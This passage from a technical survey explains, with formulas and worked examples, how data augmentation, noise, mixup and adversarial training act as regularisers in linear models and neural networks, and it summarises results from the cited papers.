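
$$\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

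Excess error here means the mean squared distance between the predictions and the noiseless labels, taken over the original and altered training inputs together. For plain training on the augmented data, with the labels copied, Yang, Dong and colleagues obtain

$$\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}}+d')\,\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad 0\le d'\le d_{\text{aug}}.$$

Plain training still searches all $d$ dimensions. The copies help less than new examples would, because each one carries the noise of its original along with its label. (One line of the published proof gives the dimension of the constrained space as $d_{\text{aug}}$, but the result needs $d-d_{\text{aug}}$.)

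The size of $d'$ depends on the alteration. Take a single input whose true weight is zero. If the augmentation reverses its sign, plain training sets the weight to zero, as in the two-input model, so $d'=0$. If the augmentation doubles the input instead, least squares gives

$$w = \frac{\sum_i (x_iy_i + 2x_iy_i)}{\sum_i (x_i^2+4x_i^2)} = 0.6\,\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2},$$

which is 60% of the weight that ordinary regression would have fitted to the noise. The excess error is $0.9\sigma^2/n$, so $d'=0.9$. The constraint gives a weight of exactly zero in both cases. Part of this gap comes from counting errors on the doubled inputs, since on the originals alone plain training has an excess error of only $0.36\sigma^2/n$. But the leftover weight matters under distribution shift. If the input later takes values ten times as large, its contribution to the error grows a hundredfold, while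 the constrained model's predictions do not change at all.

Yang, Dong and colleagues simulated a problem with 50 examples, a noise variance of 1 and 30 inputs, at most five of which had nonzero true weights. The augmentation left some inputs unchanged, doubled others and reversed the signs of the rest.

| Training method | Dimensions that fit noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation (error on the original inputs) | 30 | 0.6 |
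| Consistency constraint, 20 inputs altered | 10 | 0.2 |
| Consistency constraint, 25 inputs altered | 5 | 0.1 |
| Plain augmented training, 25 inputs altered | $5+d'$ | between 0.1 and 0.6 |

When the augmentation reverses all 25 signs, plain training has the same error as the constraint, 0.1. When the augmentation doubles all 25 inputs, each input adds at most 0.9 to $d'$, so the error can reach 0.55. The simulated errors matched the formulas.

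A constraint on the training examples restricts a linear model's outputs on new inputs more than it restricts a neural network's. Once $w$ has no component along a direction, moving any input along that direction leaves the linear model's output unchanged. A neural network can give the same output for every training image and its augmented copies, but still give different outputs for the augmented copies of a new image.

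For a network with one hidden layer, Yang, Dong and colleagues constrain the hidden layer's outputs and derive an error bound proportional to $\sqrt{(d-d_{\text{aug}})/n}$. When the augmentation alters all but one direction, this bound is proportional to $\sqrt{1/n}$, while their bound for plain training with one copy per example is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Both are upper bounds, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than the exact linear formulas do.

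For deep classifiers, the constraint applies to unlabelled examples and requires a margin, so that predictions stay consistent even if the network's parameters change slightly. The result also requires that, for any small set of images from a class, the images that share an altered copy with them make up a noticeably larger set. A classifier that rarely changes its prediction between an image and its copies then cannot divide a class into two large parts, and the labelled examples are needed only to identify which class is which. For $K$ classes, this takes on the order of $K\log K$ labelled examples regardless of the network's size, though a larger network needs more unlabelled examples.

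### Averaging over a group of transformations

Many developers draw a fresh random alteration at every training step instead of storing a fixed set of copies. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) analyses this practice when the alterations form a group, which is a set of transformations, such as image rotations, that one can chain together and undo. The orbit of an example is the set of all versions the group can produce from it. Training with fresh alterations is stochastic gradient descent on the average loss over each example's orbit.

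Suppose that transformed examples have exactly the same distribution as the originals, as they would if photographs of birds were equally common at every angle. The orbit average then has the same expected value as the ordinary loss but varies less between examples. The reason is the standard decomposition of a variance into two parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid\text{orbit}]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell\mid\text{orbit})\big].$$

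Averaging over each orbit removes the variation within orbits but not the variation between them. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) presents Chen and colleagues' result in this form.

For example, suppose a classifier has losses of 0.1 and 0.5 on the two mirror images in one orbit, and 0.3 and 0.7 on the two in another, with all four images equally likely. The variance of the loss is 0.05. The orbit averages are 0.3 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.01. Averaged losses on 1,000 examples therefore estimate this classifier's expected loss as precisely as ordinary losses on 5,000.

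This matters for training because noisy loss estimates can easily lead a learner to choose the wrong function. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging lowers the Rademacher complexity of the losses, a measure of how closely the losses can fit random noise. The function class still contains functions that give different outputs for an image and its rotation. Chen and colleagues also find that, in maximum likelihood estimation, augmentation cannot always match the precision of a method that enforces the invariance directly, which agrees with the gap $d'$ in the linear calculation.

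Exact invariance is a strong assumption. For example, rotated photographs are rarer than upright ones because most people hold a camera upright. Chen and colleagues extend most of their results to approximate invariance, where averaging still lowers variance but adds a bias. The bias depends on a Wasserstein distance between the original and transformed data, which is roughly how far examples would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is large and the variance was already small, the added bias can outweigh the reduction in variance. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, random flips and crops raised a network's test accuracy, especially when it trained on only half the data. This fits the theory, since lowering variance should help most when data are scarce.

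### Reshaping the eigenvalues of the data

Masking and cutout change the distribution of images drastically, so the group analysis does not cover them. Lin and colleagues analyse such augmentations for linear models. Assume for now that an augmentation is correct on average, $\mathbb{E}[A(x)] = x$, and let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the alterations, averaged over the training examples. Averaging the squared loss over the alterations gives

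$$\frac1n\sum_i (y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2 + w^\top C\,w.$$

Adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every input gives $C=\sigma^2I$, and hence the ridge penalty of the previous section. Random masking sets each input to zero with probability $\beta$ and divides the remaining inputs by $1-\beta$, which keeps each input's expected value unchanged. $C$ is then diagonal, and each entry is $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times the mean square of the corresponding input. Masking therefore penalises a weight more heavily when its input has a larger mean square.

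Rescaling the inputs to $C^{-1/2}x$ and the weights to $C^{1/2}w$ turns this penalty into an ordinary ridge penalty. If the original inputs have covariance $\Sigma$, the rescaled ones have covariance $C^{-1/2}\Sigma C^{-1/2}$. Training with augmentation is thus ridge regression on data whose covariance has different eigenvalues (the variances along the data's principal directions). The equivalence would be exact if $C$ were fixed in advance, but $C$ depends on the training data. Lin and colleagues prove that this dependence makes little difference for many common augmentations.

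The ridge term lowers the estimator's variance, while the effect of the new eigenvalues depends on which directions determine the label. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ multiplies the fitted weight along a direction of variance $\mu$ by roughly $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$. It therefore preserves the weights along high-variance directions and suppresses the others, which works well if the label depends on the high-variance directions. Masking removes this preference when the inputs are uncorrelated, because the rescaled data then have the same variance in every direction.

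Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 100 and 1, the label equals the first input, and there is plenty of data. Adding noise of variance 1 to both inputs during training gives the first input a weight of 100/101, with a mean squared error of about 0.01. Masking each input half the time instead gives it a weight of 0.5, with an error of 25, a quarter of the label's variance.

Masking reduces variance more than input noise does. When there are many more examples than inputs, a developer can also keep the bias small by masking less often. This stops working when there are many more inputs than examples. As the masking probability approaches zero, the trained weights approach the exact fit to the training data that minimises a norm in which each squared weight is multiplied by the variance of its input. Training without augmentation instead gives the ordinary minimum-norm fit, which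 explains the labels mainly through high-variance directions. The masked fit treats all directions equally, and a small sample determines only a small share of them. In simulations, even very weak masking produced a visibly different error from no masking.

Lin and colleagues find that models trained with group transformations can also generalise poorly when they have more inputs than training examples. They note that Chen and colleagues' favourable results apply mainly to models with fewer inputs than examples or with a separate regulariser. Masking irrelevant inputs more often than relevant ones reduces the bias, but this requires knowing which inputs are relevant. If the relevant inputs are masked more often, Lin and colleagues' bound on the bias is no better than for a model that always predicts zero.

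Storing a fixed set of altered copies also differs from drawing fresh alterations at every step. In a simulation with 128 inputs, the test error of ordinary least squares peaked at about 128 examples, where the model could only just fit the data exactly. With $k$ stored copies per example, the peak moved to about $128/k$ examples, as if the copies were additional data. With fresh alterations, the peak disappeared, as it does under a ridge penalty.

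### Why regression suffers more than classification

Halving every weight in a regression model makes its predictions inaccurate but does not change their signs. In the masking example with variances of 100 and 1, a classifier that predicts whether the label is positive would make no errors.

Lin and colleagues formalise this for a problem with one informative input and many uninformative ones. Let $S$ be the fitted weight on the informative input and $T$ the combined size of the weights on the others, with each weight scaled by the standard deviation of its input. For Gaussian inputs, the probability of a classification error, leaving aside noise in the labels, is

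$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{S}{T}.$$

The model is wrong a quarter of the time when $S$ equals $T$, and about 3% of the time when $S$ is ten times $T$. Augmentation can greatly shrink both $S$ and $T$ without changing their ratio.

The same reasoning applies to augmentations that are wrong on average, such as doubling every input while keeping the label. In regression, this halves the trained weights and biases every prediction on ordinary test data, but it does not affect classification. Lin and colleagues prove that their error bound for classification depends only on the reshaped eigenvalues if the average alteration preserves the sign of the informative input and affects that input independently of the others. Individual alterations may reverse the sign.

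### Correctly labelled data that raise the error

Yang, Dong and colleagues assume in their calculation that there is enough varied data to determine a unique solution. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that without this assumption, a label-preserving augmentation can make the model worse, even in a noiseless linear problem.

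In their example, the true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$. The inputs are uncorrelated, and the first has variance 1 and the second variance 10. The only training example is $(0,0,1)$, with label 1. Many weight vectors fit it, and the one with the smallest 2-norm is $(0,0,1)$. Only its first weight is wrong, so its mean squared error on new data is $1\times1^2 = 1$.

We now add an altered copy, $(1,1,0)$. Its true label is $1+0=1$, the same as the original's, so the augmentation preserves the label. Fitting both examples requires $w_3=1$ and $w_1+w_2=1$, and the smallest such weights are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The error is now $1\times0.5^2+10\times0.5^2 = 2.75$.

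Requiring equal outputs on the example and its copy gives the same answer. The constraint removes only wrong functions, yet the error nearly triples. Too many functions remain, and the minimum-norm rule selects one that splits the new information evenly between the first two weights, although an error in the second weight adds ten times as much to the total error as an equal error in the first.

In general, let $v$ be the change in the fitted weights that the extra data cause and $r$ the error in the weights that remains afterwards. Raghunathan and colleagues show that the extra data reduce the mean squared error by

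$$v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,r^\top\Sigma v.$$

The first term cannot be negative. The second term is negative when learning one part of the truth pushes the weights further from the truth in directions where the data vary a lot. In the example, the terms are 2.75 and $-4.5$. Their sum is $-1.75$, which corresponds to the increase of 1.75.

They list three conditions, any one of which rules out harm. The first is that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance in all directions, so errors have the same relative weight in the norm as on the test data. The second is that the original and extra data together span every direction, so the minimum-norm rule has no effect on the solution. The third is that the extra data consist of a single point along a principal direction of the input distribution.

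Their remedy, robust self-training, first trains a standard model without augmentation, then trains a second model to fit the augmented data while staying close to the standard model's predictions on unlabelled inputs. In the example, with enough unlabelled inputs to determine the variances, the second model minimises $w_1^2+10w_2^2$ subject to $w_1+w_2=1$. The solution is $w_1=10/11$ and $w_2=1/11$, and the error falls to 0.09. In general, the second model is the permitted function whose predictions are closest to the standard model's. The true function is also permitted, and moving to the nearest point of a flat set never increases the distance to another point in that set.

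Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression, robust self-training never does worse than the standard model on ordinary data and achieves the lowest possible error on altered data. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with neural networks, robust self-training with extra unlabelled images was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training on both unaltered and adversarially altered images, at every training set size they tried. Without the extra images, the accuracy lost through adversarial training shrank as the labelled training set grew. This fits their explanation that the loss comes from having too little data, though it does not rule out other causes.

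### Misspecified augmentation

When an alteration changes the correct label, a hard consistency constraint excludes the true function, and collecting more data does not remove the resulting error. Plain training on mislabelled copies has a similar problem. For example, suppose $y = x + e$, where $x$ has a mean square of 1, and the augmentation doubles $x$ but keeps the label. Plain training on equal numbers of originals and copies finds a weight of 0.6 instead of the true 1, and its squared error stays at 0.16 even with unlimited data.

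A finite consistency penalty avoids this if the developer chooses its strength well. Adding $\lambda$ times the mean squared difference between the two outputs gives a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ on average. The best $\lambda$ in this example is $\sigma^2/n$, which balances the bias from the wrong constraint against the noise in the labels. As $n$ grows, this $\lambda$ approaches 0 and the weight approaches 1.

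Yang, Dong and colleagues prove a general version. Let $B$ be the root-mean-square change that the augmentation makes to the true label. With the best $\lambda$, the excess error of the penalised model is at most

$$\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{n} + B\sigma\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}},$$

where $T$ is large if the alterations are small relative to the inputs. Both terms go to zero as $n$ grows, while plain training keeps a bias that does not depend on $n$. The penalty has this advantage because it never trains the model to predict a wrong label on an altered input.

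The comparison somewhat favors the penalty, because $\lambda$ can be adjusted while the weight on the copies in plain training is held fixed. A developer who reduced the weight on the copies as the data grew could also make the bias vanish in the doubling example.

In 2022, Yang, Dong and colleagues compared plain augmented training with the consistency penalty on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 labelled images with seven augmented copies of each, and averaged the results over five runs. Plain augmented training reached 69.4% accuracy. The consistency penalty reached 70.6% at $\lambda=5$ but only 68.7% at $\lambda=20$, so the hard constraint of the linear theory would probably have been a poor choice. The penalty helped most with few copies, leading by 2.1 percentage points with one copy per image and by 1.0 with fifteen.

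They also varied how many random transformations they stacked on each copy, keeping $\lambda$ at 10.

| Transformations per copy | Plain augmented training | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 69.7% | 69.0% |

After ten transformations, many images are hard to recognise, and Yang, Dong and colleagues think that the penalty then enforces agreement between images whose labels really differ. The most misspecified augmentation reduced accuracy more with the penalty than with plain training. This is consistent with their theorem, which assumes the best $\lambda$ for each augmentation, and a smaller $\lambda$ might have reversed the result. In practice, how well the penalty works with misspecified augmentation depends on tuning $\lambda$. These accuracies all come from the ordinary test set, so they don't measure performance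 under distribution shift.

### Recent results beyond linear models

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk and Its Further Understanding*, connect plain augmented training to consistency regularisation for any classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For an altered copy $x'$ with the same label,

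$$-\ln q(y\mid x') = -\ln q(y\mid x) + \ln\frac{q(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x')}.$$

The average loss on altered examples equals the average loss on the originals plus a gap term, which can be interpreted as consistency regularisation. The identity is elementary, but it holds without assuming linearity or that the alterations form a group, so it also covers irreversible alterations such as cropping.

However, the gap term can be negative, so it is not a true penalty. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on the original and 0.8 on the copy, the term is $-0.29$, even though the two predictions differ. A consistency penalty based on a distance would be positive in this case.

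Yang, Deng and colleagues also argue that the gap term is harmful early in training. At that stage, alterations change many of the network's internal features, and the term weakens the model's reliance on informative features as well as uninformative ones. They therefore multiply the term by an adjustable coefficient, and report lower error than standard augmentation on several image datasets. Their argument about early training is much less certain than the identity because it relies on an order-of-magnitude approximation and an assumption about how much the features change.

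*The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) is about how strong an augmentation should be. It starts from an existing bound on the generalisation gap, the expected difference between a model's loss on new data and on its training data. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the gap is at most $\sqrt{I/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $I$ is the mutual information between the training set and the trained model, which measures how much one could learn about the training set from the model. With 10,000 examples and $I=100$, the bound is about 0.07.

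For augmented training, Bouyahia and colleagues derive a bound with three terms: the divergence between the original and augmented distributions, the model's dependence on the training examples, and its sensitivity to the particular transformations sampled during training. They control all three terms with the group diameter, which is the largest distance that any transformation can move an input. As the diameter grows, the model retains less information about individual examples, but the augmented data becomes less realistic and both the divergence and the sensitivity increase. Chen and colleagues had already found a trade-off between bias and variance under approximate invariance. Bouyahia and colleagues add a bound that depends on the learning algorithm as well as the function class, and a single quantity that governs the trade-off. In their experiments with small rotations and translations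 of handwritten digits and clothing images, the bound tracked the measured gap.

The diameter is a crude guide to which augmentations are safe, because it measures only distance, not changes in meaning. Mirroring a photograph can change almost every pixel, but if mirrored scenes are as common as the originals, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is zero. Erasing a short stroke moves an image much less, but it can change the label by turning an 8 into a 3.

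## Neural networks, where the equivalence is approximate

The penalties are exact for linear models but not for neural networks. A smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so the same calculation still works approximately at each example separately.

### The gradient penalty

Write $\ell(x)$ for the loss on one example as a function of its input, with the network and the label fixed. Its gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ lists the slope of the loss in each input. For a small alteration $\delta$,

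$$\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \nabla\ell(x)\cdot\delta + \text{remainder}.$$

By the definition of the dual norm, the middle term can reach at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*$ when $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$. Averaging over the training set gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x_i+\delta) = \frac1n\sum_i\ell(x_i) + \varepsilon\,\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla\ell(x_i)\|_* + o(\varepsilon),$$

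where $o(\varepsilon)$ is a remainder that shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. Xie and Huo prove this for losses with a uniformly continuous gradient whose dual norm has a finite average. Many networks break the first condition. They use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so their slope jumps at zero.

For such networks, *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) gives a bound instead. It defines $\omega(\varepsilon)$ as the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within a distance $\varepsilon$ of any input. The worst loss is then at most $\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon)$. If the loss is smooth, $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is of order $\varepsilon^2$ times the curvature, but in a ReLU network it can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small.

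In linear regression, the gradient penalty is the middle term of the dual form, and the remainder is $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$. In the earlier example, with a residual of 0.5 and a max-norm radius of 0.1, the expansion gives a loss of 0.55, and the true value is 0.64.

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is the prediction error times the slope of the network's scores. If a binary classifier gives the correct label a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the score $z$ falls by 10 per unit increase in one input, the loss gradient for that input has size $10(1-p)$. This is 5 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.1 at $p=0.99$, so the penalty discourages steep scores mainly on examples that the network gets wrong or barely right. Training can lower the penalty either by flattening the scores or by making the network more confident in the correct labels.

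The expansion becomes misleading when the model is confident. At $p=0.99$ the loss is 0.010. An alteration of 0.01 raises it to 0.011, as the gradient predicts. For an alteration of 0.5 the gradient predicts a loss of 0.06, but the loss rises to 0.92 because the alteration pushes the score below zero and flips the predicted class.

### The average slope and the steepest slope

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, point out that the expansion penalises the average gradient. This is total variation regularisation, a standard tool for removing noise from images. They contrast it with Lipschitz regularisation, which penalises the largest gradient. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in its domain.

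If one network's loss has a slope of 1 at every example, and another's has a slope of 100 at one example in a hundred and 0 at the rest, both have an average slope of 1, but their steepest slopes are 1 and 100. Total variation depends on the average slope, so it can stay low despite sharp jumps if few examples lie on them. A classifier's scores can therefore be flat within each class and change sharply between classes. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, total variation is the perimeter of its decision region, which links this penalty to the exact result of Bungert and colleagues.

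If the loss has a small Lipschitz constant $L$, no alteration of size $\varepsilon$ can raise any example's loss by more than $L\varepsilon$. A small average gradient limits only the average increase, and only to first order. But nobody can compute the Lipschitz constant of a large network. Finlay and colleagues found that multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gave upper bounds of at least $10^{12}$ for their networks, while the largest gradients they observed, which are lower bounds, were of the order of 10. During training they penalise the largest gradient in each batch, which underestimates the true constant.

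One measure of how much these penalties change a real network is the size of the loss gradient on test images. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) measured it in the 2-norm for 34-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Error, unaltered images | Error, 2-norm attack of radius 0.1 | Average gradient | Largest gradient |
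|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.1% | 54.0% | 1.90 | 85.2 |
| One-step max-norm adversarial training | 3.9% | 23.3% | 1.10 | 35.8 |
| Penalty on average gradient (0.01) | 3.6% | 13.5% | 0.59 | 32.1 |
| Penalties on average (0.01) and largest (0.1) | 4.1% | 12.5% | 0.55 | 4.1 |
| Penalties on average (0.1) and largest (0.1) | 5.4% | 10.3% | 1.19 | 32.0 |

The penalty on the average gradient cut that gradient by about two thirds and the error under attack by three quarters. Adding a penalty on the largest gradient made that gradient eight times smaller but lowered the error under attack by only one percentage point, so the average seems to matter more at this radius. The last row fits the theory less well, because that network had the lowest error under attack but twice the average gradient of the network above it. This may be because the loss gradient depends on the network's confidence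 as well as on how steeply its scores change with the input.

Finlay and colleagues also prove a generalisation result for a learner that can choose any function and is penalised on that function's true Lipschitz constant. Under conditions on the loss, its solution converges, as the data grow, to the one it would choose with unlimited data. The error bound shrinks like $(\log n/n)^{1/(m+2)}$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions along which the data actually vary. If $m=10$, halving the bound takes roughly 4,000 times as much data. The theorem assumes that the penalty uses the steepest slope over the whole input space, whereas training measures slopes only at the examples.

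### Random noise

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, did the corresponding expansion for noise long before adversarial training existed. Add independent noise $\xi$ with mean zero and a small variance $\eta^2$ to each input of a network $f$. To order $\eta^2$, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big(f(x+\xi)-y\big)^2 \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \eta^2\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2 + \eta^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\nabla^2f(x),$$

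where $\nabla^2f$ is the sum of the second derivatives, a measure of curvature. (Bishop's printed formula halves the last term, apparently by mistake, but his argument does not depend on it.) The slope term is the nonlinear version of the ridge penalty that noise produces in a linear model.

The curvature term can be negative without limit, so it is not a penalty. If the network's prediction is too high at some input, a sharp peak there reduces the term, because noise moves the input off the peak and lowers the average prediction.

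Bishop shows that the curvature term is negligible at the minimum. With plenty of data and a network flexible enough to represent the best prediction, noise moves the solution away from the average label at each input only by an amount of order $\eta^2$. The curvature term multiplies this difference by another $\eta^2$, so it is of order $\eta^4$. Individual labels can be far from the prediction as long as their average at each input is close to it. But a finite dataset usually has just one label per input, so the network must fit nearly every label for the argument to hold. The argument also applies only at the minimum, so it gives no guarantee about a network whose training is stopped early.

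Noise penalises the squared slope, which puts it between total variation and Lipschitz regularisation. A network with a slope of 100 at one example in a hundred and zero elsewhere has the same average slope as one with a slope of 1 everywhere, but its average squared slope is a hundred times larger. For a binary classifier trained with cross-entropy, Bishop's penalty is proportional to $p(1-p)\|\nabla z\|_2^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 25 times larger at $p=0.5$ than at $p=0.99$, so noise mainly discourages steep scores where $p$ is near 0.5.

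### Mixup

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Mixup Regularization* that blending pairs of examples in random proportions, as mixup does, is exactly equivalent to shrinking every input and label towards its average over the training set, then adding random noise with mean zero to both. If all proportions are equally likely, the shrinking multiplies each distance from the average by 0.75. With ten equally common classes, this lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to 0.775 and raises the other nine from 0 to 0.025, which discourages extreme confidence.

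Mixup discourages bends between examples, whereas noise discourages slopes of any kind. They differ because mixup moves the label along with the input. For squared error, the slope term in the expansion pulls the network's slope at each example towards that of a linear regression of the label changes on the input changes, rather than towards zero. A linear model has no bends to discourage, and Carratino and colleagues prove that mixup leaves the solution of linear least squares with an intercept unchanged.

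Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, expand around the original examples instead. For binary labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1 and predicted probabilities $p_i$ of label 1, the first-order term is

$$\frac{c}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\nabla z(x_i)\cdot(\bar x-x_i),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input and $c$ is the average fraction of the way that mixup moves an example towards another. Two further terms involve the squared slope and the curvature.

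If the score is linear without an intercept and the inputs average zero, an example that the model classifies correctly contributes $c\,|p_i-y_i|\,|z_i|$, which penalises large scores. A misclassified example contributes the negative of this amount, because mixing moves its score back towards zero and lowers its loss. *MixupE* (2022) identifies these possible negative values as a weakness of mixup and adds a separate penalty on the first-order derivatives to compensate.

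Zhang and colleagues use their expansion to explain why mixup gives networks some resistance to one-step attacks. For logistic regression that classifies every training example correctly, they prove that the second-order approximation of the mixup loss is at least as large as that of the adversarial loss at a certain 2-norm radius, so minimising the first limits the second. But for each example, this radius is at most $c$ times the distance to the decision boundary, and $c$ is one third when all mixing proportions are equally likely. A change that small cannot alter the prediction, so the theorem limits how much the loss can rise but does not cover any attack that succeeds.

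A Taylor expansion may also be inaccurate over a distance as large as a third of the way to another random image. Zhang and colleagues compared the true and approximate mixup losses while training a logistic regression and a two-layer network on a small synthetic dataset, and the curves nearly coincided. In a harder test, Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet on CIFAR-10 with their approximate formula in place of mixup, and its loss and accuracy closely followed those of real mixup. They left out the curvature term because it made training unstable, so this result supports only a shortened version of the expansion. They also evaluated the penalty terms on trained networks. Networks trained with mixup had lower values than networks trained without it, including those trained on the shrunken data, which suggests that mixup's noise contributes to the reduction.

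### Replacing the search with a penalty

If the gradient penalty fully explained adversarial training, a developer could penalise the gradient directly instead of searching for the worst alteration. Finlay and Oberman tried this on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer network. They penalised the squared 1-norm of the loss gradient, because the 1-norm is dual to the max norm, and compared the result with 7-step adversarial training. They attacked each image with four methods, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful alteration. Radii are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

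| Training | Error, unaltered | Error, radius 2 | Error, radius 8 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, radius 2 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, radius 8 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |

The penalty reproduces most of the effect in about half the training time. The best penalised network is 1.7 percentage points behind the best adversarially trained one at radius 2 and 12.7 points behind at radius 8. The gap should grow with radius, because the penalty is a first-order approximation. Finlay and Oberman describe the two methods as competitive, which is fair for training time, but the network trained adversarially at radius 2 has lower error than both penalised networks in every column.

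To save time, Finlay and Oberman estimate the gradient from the change in loss over a short step in the attack direction. This estimate includes some of the curvature, so the experiment does not isolate the first-order term. They regard including curvature as a benefit, since a robust network needs a small $\omega(\varepsilon)$ as well as a small gradient. The estimate also makes their penalty partly a one-step attack.

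The choice of norm matters as much for networks as it does for linear models. Finlay and colleagues compared a network trained with 2-norm penalties with published results for Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained against a max-norm adversary. Each network had the lower error under the kind of attack that its own training had penalised. At a max-norm radius of 8, the 2-norm network's error was 91.6% and the adversarially trained network's was 54.2%. Under a 2-norm attack of radius 100/255, their errors were 37.2% and roughly 90%, respectively.

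### When training defeats the search

A small gradient is not enough for robustness. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 makes their slopes 100 times smaller but leaves the decision boundary unchanged. The loss must also stay low between the points the search checks, and a weak search checks very few.

Suppose that along the attack direction the loss at distance $t$ from a training image is $a\sin^2(\pi t/\varepsilon)$. The loss is zero at the image and at distance $\varepsilon$, but reaches $a$ halfway between. The gradient at the image is also zero. A search that takes one full step of size $\varepsilon$ finds zero loss, so training against this search gives no loss to reduce, however large $a$ is.

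Something like this happens in practice, as in Mądry and colleagues' one-step training. It can also happen abruptly, with accuracy under a multi-step attack suddenly falling to about zero while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. *Fast is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) calls this catastrophic overfitting. The paper also reports that one-step training can work well if each step starts from a random point and training stops before the collapse. The objective is the same before and after the collapse, so it does not by itself determine how training restricts the network.

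### Smoothness that stays at the training examples

Even a perfect search controls the network only around the inputs on which it runs. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) states this limit for a method that combines the two ideas of this section. For each sampled input, the method searches for the alteration that produces the largest ratio of output change to input change, and penalises the ratio if it exceeds a target $K$. This makes the network approximately $K$-Lipschitz around the sampled points. Other methods do narrow the function class, because they cap the norm of every weight matrix and so limit the Lipschitz constant everywhere. Terjék notes that an early version, which clipped the weights, could exclude the best function.

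As with a consistency constraint, smoothness at a network's training images need not carry over to new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that after a certain point in ordinary adversarial training, further training kept lowering the error on attacked training images but raised it on attacked test images. They call this robust overfitting. Stopping early avoided most of the rise in test error. Adding data augmentation or a conventional penalty did not improve much on early stopping, so a second restriction of this kind does not reliably correct the first one's failure to carry over to new images.

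### Random labels

Replacing the true labels with random ones tests whether augmentation shrinks the function class enough to guarantee good predictions. If it did, the network could not fit labels that carry no information. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that a large image network fitted random labels almost perfectly even when trained on randomly altered copies of each image.

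Augmentation still allows a function to fit random labels, provided that no altered copy of one training image coincides with a copy of another. It rules out functions that give an image and its copies different labels, but random labels can be fitted by giving each image and all its copies the same label. Chen and colleagues' theorem that averaging over copies lowers Rademacher complexity still holds, but for a large network the lowered value can be too high to give a useful guarantee. Mixup is harder to satisfy because it also sets targets for points between images, and Carratino and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it made networks more robust to corrupted labels.

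An elementary guarantee still holds for networks. Suppose that training minimises the loss plus $\lambda$ times a nonnegative penalty that is zero for constant functions. Finlay and colleagues note that the penalty at the minimum is then at most $C/\lambda$, where $C$ is the loss of a constant prediction, because otherwise the constant prediction would give a lower total. With ten equally common classes, $C$ is $\ln 10\approx2.3$. At the weight of 0.01 in their CIFAR-10 experiment, this guarantees only that the average gradient on the training set is at most about 230.

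The ordinary network in that experiment, trained with no penalty, had an average gradient of 1.90 on test images, so the guarantee excludes almost nothing that training would have produced without the penalty. Yet the penalised network had an average gradient of 0.59 and a quarter of the ordinary network's error under attack. The penalty worked by changing which of the many available functions training selected, and one can infer very little about that choice from the size of the function class.

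## Theory of when a restriction helps under shift

The same penalty can raise accuracy on one shifted dataset and lower it on another. To predict which will happen, we need to know both how the data change and which functions training penalizes.

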